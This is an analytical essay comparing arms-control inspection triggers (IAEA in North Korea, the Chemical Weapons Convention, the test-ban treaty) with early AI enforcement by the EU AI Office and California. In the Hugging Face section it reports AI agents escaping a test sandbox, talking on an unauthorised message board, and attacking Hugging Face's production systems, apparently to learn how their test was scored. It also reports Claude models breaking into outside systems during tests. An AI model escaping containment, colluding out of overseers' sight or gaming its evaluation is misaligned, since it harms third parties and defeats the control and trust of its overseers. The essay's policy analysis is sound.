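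In May 1992, North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had less than 100 grams of plutonium, all from one round of reprocessing in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the radioactive waste from reprocessing. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explains that the samples matched neither each other nor the declared history of the fuel. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, compared them to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the Security Council, according to the IAEA (1993). North Korea must have had more plutonium than it declared, but the analysis could not show whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

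The IAEA could answer that question from the waste. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre that looked like waste stores. Two IAEA officials had visited one of them, a building, in September 1992. They saw a single storey with military equipment in it, but images taken during construction showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. Somebody had covered the other site with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

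Blix first asked for an informal visit, which the agency thought North Korea would find easier to accept. The formal demand, which listed the discrepancies and named the two sites, went out on 9 February 1993, seven months after the first discrepancies appeared. North Korea refused, objecting that the sites were military and that the agency was using a third party's information. On 25 February the Board declared without a vote that access was essential and urgent. A speaker in an oral history from PNNL, an American national laboratory, recalls that the satellite images were enough to persuade the Board. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, 51 days after the demand, the Board found it in breach and reported it to the Security Council.

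The UN Security Council's *Resolution 825 (1993)*, which called on North Korea to comply, passed with 13 votes in favour and with China and Pakistan abstaining. Fischer's *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (1997) describes what followed. North Korea suspended its withdrawal but kept obstructing inspectors, and in 1994 it unloaded its reactor in such disorder that nobody could reconstruct the fuel's history. When the United States proposed sanctions, North Korea warned that they would mean war. The two governments then agreed that North Korea would freeze its programme in return for two new reactors worth about $4 billion, and that inspectors would wait at least five years to see the suspected waste stores. The inspectors never gained access, according to 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023).

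The trigger worked well in North Korea. The samples exposed a false declaration within months, outside intelligence showed where to look, and the Board backed the demand in 16 days. The effort failed at the next step because no government would risk a war to get two buildings inspected. Fischer thinks the bargain was probably worthwhile if it ended the weapons programme, since the United States cared more about stopping further plutonium production than about finding out how much already existed. Governments that discovered a secret training run might likewise settle for a halt to further training without learning what the finished model could do.

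The crisis left the agency hesitant to ask again, according to Acton and colleagues. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that looked like a secret reactor. Inspectors found uranium particles there that did not match Syria's declared material. They asked for voluntary access to three other sites, and Syria repeatedly refused. Acton and colleagues urged the IAEA to make its request binding, arguing that legal powers weaken when they go unused. The Board had earlier decided that special inspections should happen "in rare occasions only", according to Heinonen's 2010 essay for the Belfer Center, and some people took this to mean that the agency would never need them.

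### A right that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention was designed to make inspections much harder to block. Under *Article IX*, any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours. A state that wants to protect an ally therefore needs 31 of the council's 41 votes.

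By 2019, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019), although the treaty's inspectors had carried out more than 7,000 other inspections. States did not request one even when they suspected violations. The United States, for example, had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty but did not ask for an inspection.

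Syria was the hardest test. It joined the convention in 2013, after an investigation confirmed a sarin attack on a suburb of Damascus. The Executive Council then told inspectors to visit any other site that a member state linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme, unless the organisation's director-general judged a visit unwarranted or the states settled the matter by consultation. The council could not stop such a visit, but no state requested one. Trapp thinks governments feared the political risk, and that a failed inspection could have damaged the procedure. Instead, the director-general set up two special teams by agreement with the Syrian government. The teams did useful work, but they depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support. Critics could also accuse them of bias because the member states had never negotiated their terms.

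In April 2018, after another attack, the United States and two allies bombed Syrian targets. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. The three governments were evidently more willing to bomb Syria than to use an inspection procedure that every member state had accepted.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring stations already check for explosions, but nobody can inspect a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by all 44 states on a fixed list. Any member state could then request an inspection, and the accused state could not refuse it, according to the CTBTO's *On-site inspection*. At least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members would have to approve the inspection, and the team would have to arrive within six days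 of the request, because aftershocks fade and some of the radioactive traces soon decay. An AI treaty could end up in the same position if states installed power meters and network taps before they agreed on who could act on the readings.

### Why governments hold back

Accusing another state is risky because the accuser may have to reveal how it gathered its intelligence, and the accused may retaliate in trade or security. A search that finds nothing also embarrasses the accuser and makes the accused look innocent, even if it has hidden the evidence well. Suppose a government is 70% sure of a violation and thinks inspectors would have a 50% chance of finding proof if there was one. A search would then have a 35% chance of succeeding and a 65% chance of failing. Even ignoring the other risks, the government should request a search only if success would help it almost twice as much as the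 embarrassment of failure would hurt it.

Finding a violation is less likely to lead to action when the violator has powerful allies. When a joint UN investigation began to attribute chemical attacks to Syrian forces, Russia vetoed the extension of its mandate. Powerful states can also shield themselves from sanctions. Russia and the United States both missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline, in April 2012, for destroying their own chemical weapons. Trapp describes how the member states spent more than a year negotiating a decision that kept both countries cooperating and avoided any reference to the treaty's article on sanctions.

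The right to challenge might deter violations even if no state uses it, because a state that expects a challenge may never start cheating. Nobody can count the violations prevented this way. But the right did not prevent the attacks in Syria or the gaps in Syria's declaration.

Inspecting bodies do act on minor failures. At the end of 1999, almost a third of the initial declarations due under the convention had not arrived, often because governments lacked the laws or staff to prepare them. The treaty's secretariat avoided calling these governments violators and sent officials to help them and collect the declarations. An AI regulator could probably chase late filings just as easily, but that is little evidence that it could get inspectors into a rival power's data centre.

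### Triggers that need no accuser

In June 2026 Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University proposed a way to trigger inspections without anyone having to make an accusation. An AI treaty organisation would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and readings that companies volunteer. An anomaly in the compute data would automatically trigger the right to inspect. In the database the researchers used, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, multilateral treaties use the staff of an international institution about ten times as often as bilateral ones do. The researchers think findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

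Automating inspection requests would solve part of the problem. North Korea complained that the IAEA had joined a hostile state's plot and had used a third party's information. Both complaints would have been harder to make if the request had followed automatically from a formula both sides had signed, applied to readings from equipment both sides had approved. An inspection that found nothing would embarrass nobody, and a powerful ally of the inspected state would have no accuser to pressure.

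False alarms are the main objection to automatic rules. Nobody would sign a treaty that required a visit after every alarm, since about 96% of alarms were false in the earlier example of 100,000 checks. But a rule could first require the operator to preserve its records and answer a question, then require a check for a second, independent signal, and send inspectors only if both signals were present and the operator could not document an innocent cause. Under the same assumptions, about 59 cases would reach the last step, and 57 of them would be real violations. If shared faults set off both signals on 0.5% of honest checks, about 84 cases would remain, and about two-thirds would be real. Ten inspectors or fewer could handle either caseload in a year. How well this works depends on the error rates, which nobody has measured in a working data centre.

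States also want to keep a veto. The American and Chinese governments might reject any treaty that let software trigger foreign inspections of their most valuable buildings, which is presumably why Scher and colleagues' draft requires consensus in a council that starts with those two members. The United States, Russia and China all joined the chemical weapons treaty although none of them can block an inspection alone, which is some evidence that governments will accept less control. But they were giving up weapons they considered of limited use, while AI data centres serve their largest companies and perhaps their armed forces.

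A quota could make an automatic rule easier to accept. If each state had to admit at most, say, seven automatic visits a year, it would know the worst case in advance. A violator might try to use up the quota by provoking false alarms at harmless sites, so the secretariat would need to choose among the pending cases instead of taking them in order.

Automatic triggers also move the political fight to an earlier stage, because states that cannot veto an inspection will try to set the threshold so high that it is never reached. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the triggers to later work. An automatic demand for inspection also cannot make a state admit inspectors. If a state refused, other governments would still have to decide what to do, and would face the same choice as the Security Council in 1993.

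### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first big test of AI enforcement came from an incident that no compute trigger would have caught. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models, including its flagship, Sol. Stan (2026) recounts in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models escaped from the test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in another company's software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

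The chips were doing roughly the work OpenAI had assigned them, so comparing declared and observed compute would probably have shown nothing unusual. Apparently no regulator heard the two employees' earlier warning in time.

European officials seem to have learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out this way, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The AI Office may have received a private report that Benifei did not know about. If so, it did not announce it, and the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, described Europe's response as silence. The public likewise learned from Anthropic's own announcements, between 30 July and 9 September, that Claude models had broken into outside systems in four cybersecurity tests.

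A trigger based on incidents therefore depends heavily on the developer, which usually learns of an incident first. In this case the victim also knew something about the incident. If victims had to report attacks by AI agents, regulators would have a second source, with less reason than the developer to play the incident down.

### The EU's first four months

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, days after the news from Hugging Face. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq describes two sets, one of which asked about security, independent evaluation and monitoring models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

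The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. This was a missed-report trigger in practice. The office could see from public websites which companies were late, and it could send each one a similar letter without accusing any of them of doing something dangerous.

Questions about loss of control took longer. After a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, the scientific panel contributed questions to requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed afterwards. These requests went out at least nine weeks after the office gained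 its powers.

The Commission had not publicly reported a qualified alert or an Article 92 evaluation by early December. In its account of the panel's meeting on 23 November, it mentions no steps against companies other than requests for information. The AI Office was willing to ask companies questions and could do so on its own authority, so the panel did not need an alert to prompt them. An alert would matter more if the office were reluctant to ask, or wanted to test a model without waiting for answers.

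After four months, it is too early to call this a failure. Regulators commonly start with letters, and a company that ignores one risks a fine. Still, the office has few people for the harder steps. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's budget for 2027. The 30-odd companies in the second set would give each of the 34 compliance officials about one company, before counting the leading developers, complaints or tips. Searching after every alarm in the earlier example would take more inspectors than the office has staff.

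Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the new powers, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. American pressure may discourage the office from doing so. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened retaliation. Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government's role is similar to that of the powerful patrons that have discouraged challenge inspections. It has no vote in the AI Office, but it can retaliate against the EU for enforcing the rules.

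### California goes to court

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own published safety framework required for a model with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. Fortune reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

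An outside group could make this accusation because SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. But the law gives the group no right to an answer from the state, so it may never learn whether anyone read its letter. In the EU, the AI Office must at least respond when the scientific panel issues an alert.

On 16 November, about four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. In court, the state can seek internal documents and question employees under oath, which is closer to an audit than anything SB 53 provides for a late filing.

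SB 53 might not have required a report of the break-in. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in caused neither. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, concludes that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

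### Who should decide

| Who decides | Example | What can block an inspection | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A council, by consensus | Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | One member | Still a draft |
| A council that must vote yes | Test-ban treaty | 22 of 51 members | Not in force |
| A council that can vote no | Chemical Weapons Convention | 31 of 41 members | None requested by 2019 |
| An official, backed by a board | IAEA | In practice, the state's refusal | One carried out, one refused |
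| An outside panel | EU qualified alert | 30 of 60 members, by withholding support | None made public |
| An automatic rule | Andersson Sundén and colleagues' plan | An alarm threshold set too high | Still a proposal |

A vote gives a decision political weight, but it takes time and lets members protect their friends. The chemical weapons treaty shows that letting inspections go ahead unless members vote to block them is not enough, because somebody must still request the inspection.

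A single official can move fastest. Blix did not need another state to accuse North Korea, and the Board's support came afterwards. The danger is that an official can act without a published standard of evidence, as in the Fable 5 case, or do nothing without explanation, as California's attorney general can by leaving a complaint unanswered.

Outside experts have less reason to protect a company or a government. But the members of the EU's expert panel work part-time and first met in person in November, so they are better suited to judging evidence than to ordering a search that must start within hours. An automatic rule can take effect immediately and applies equally to everyone, but it makes no allowance for unusual explanations.

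These methods can handle different steps. A rule could automatically require that records be preserved and the first questions sent. If the answers were inadequate, the head of the inspecting body could order a visit. A council could stop the visit only by a large majority within 12 hours, as in the chemical weapons treaty. Penalties should remain with a council or a court. A refusal should count as a breach in itself, so that the council would not have to prove what the inspectors would have found. The IAEA's Board used this reasoning in 1993, when it found North Korea in breach for denying access, without proving that it had made a weapon.

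### Protecting the accused

Inspecting bodies that can act without permission need limits, and arms control treaties contain good ones. The first is that a demand must give a reason. Blix's demand listed each discrepancy and each site. According to the CTBTO, a state that requests a test-ban inspection must base its request on monitoring data or lawfully gathered technical intelligence. EU requests for information must state their legal basis, purpose and deadline. By contrast, Anthropic complained that the Fable 5 order gave no details of the alleged danger. An AI treaty could require the inspecting body to name the site, the period and the rule in question, but not to reveal the exact alarm threshold.

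Inspectors' access can also be limited to what they need to answer the question. Test-ban inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods wherever possible. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a state may protect secrets unrelated to the accusation and offer another way to show that it has complied. For a data centre, one such way could be to re-run a disputed job on the sealed computers in Cankaya's design. The IAEA offered to discuss similar arrangements at Yongbyon, provided that inspectors could still take samples.

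Finally, the accused needs a chance to reply. The test-ban treaty gives a state 72 hours to explain a suspicious event before the council votes, and 48 hours to comment on the draft inspection report. The inspectors must attach those comments. For AI, the order to preserve records would have to go out before a similar 72-hour period began, though the operator could still use that time to prepare its explanation.

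Both treaties also allow penalties for states that abuse the right to accuse. The chemical weapons council can consider charging the accuser for the inspection, and the test-ban council can suspend the accuser's right to request another. Those penalties should apply only to requests made in bad faith. Governments already avoid accusing violators because of the consequences, and penalizing honest mistakes would give them another reason to stay silent.
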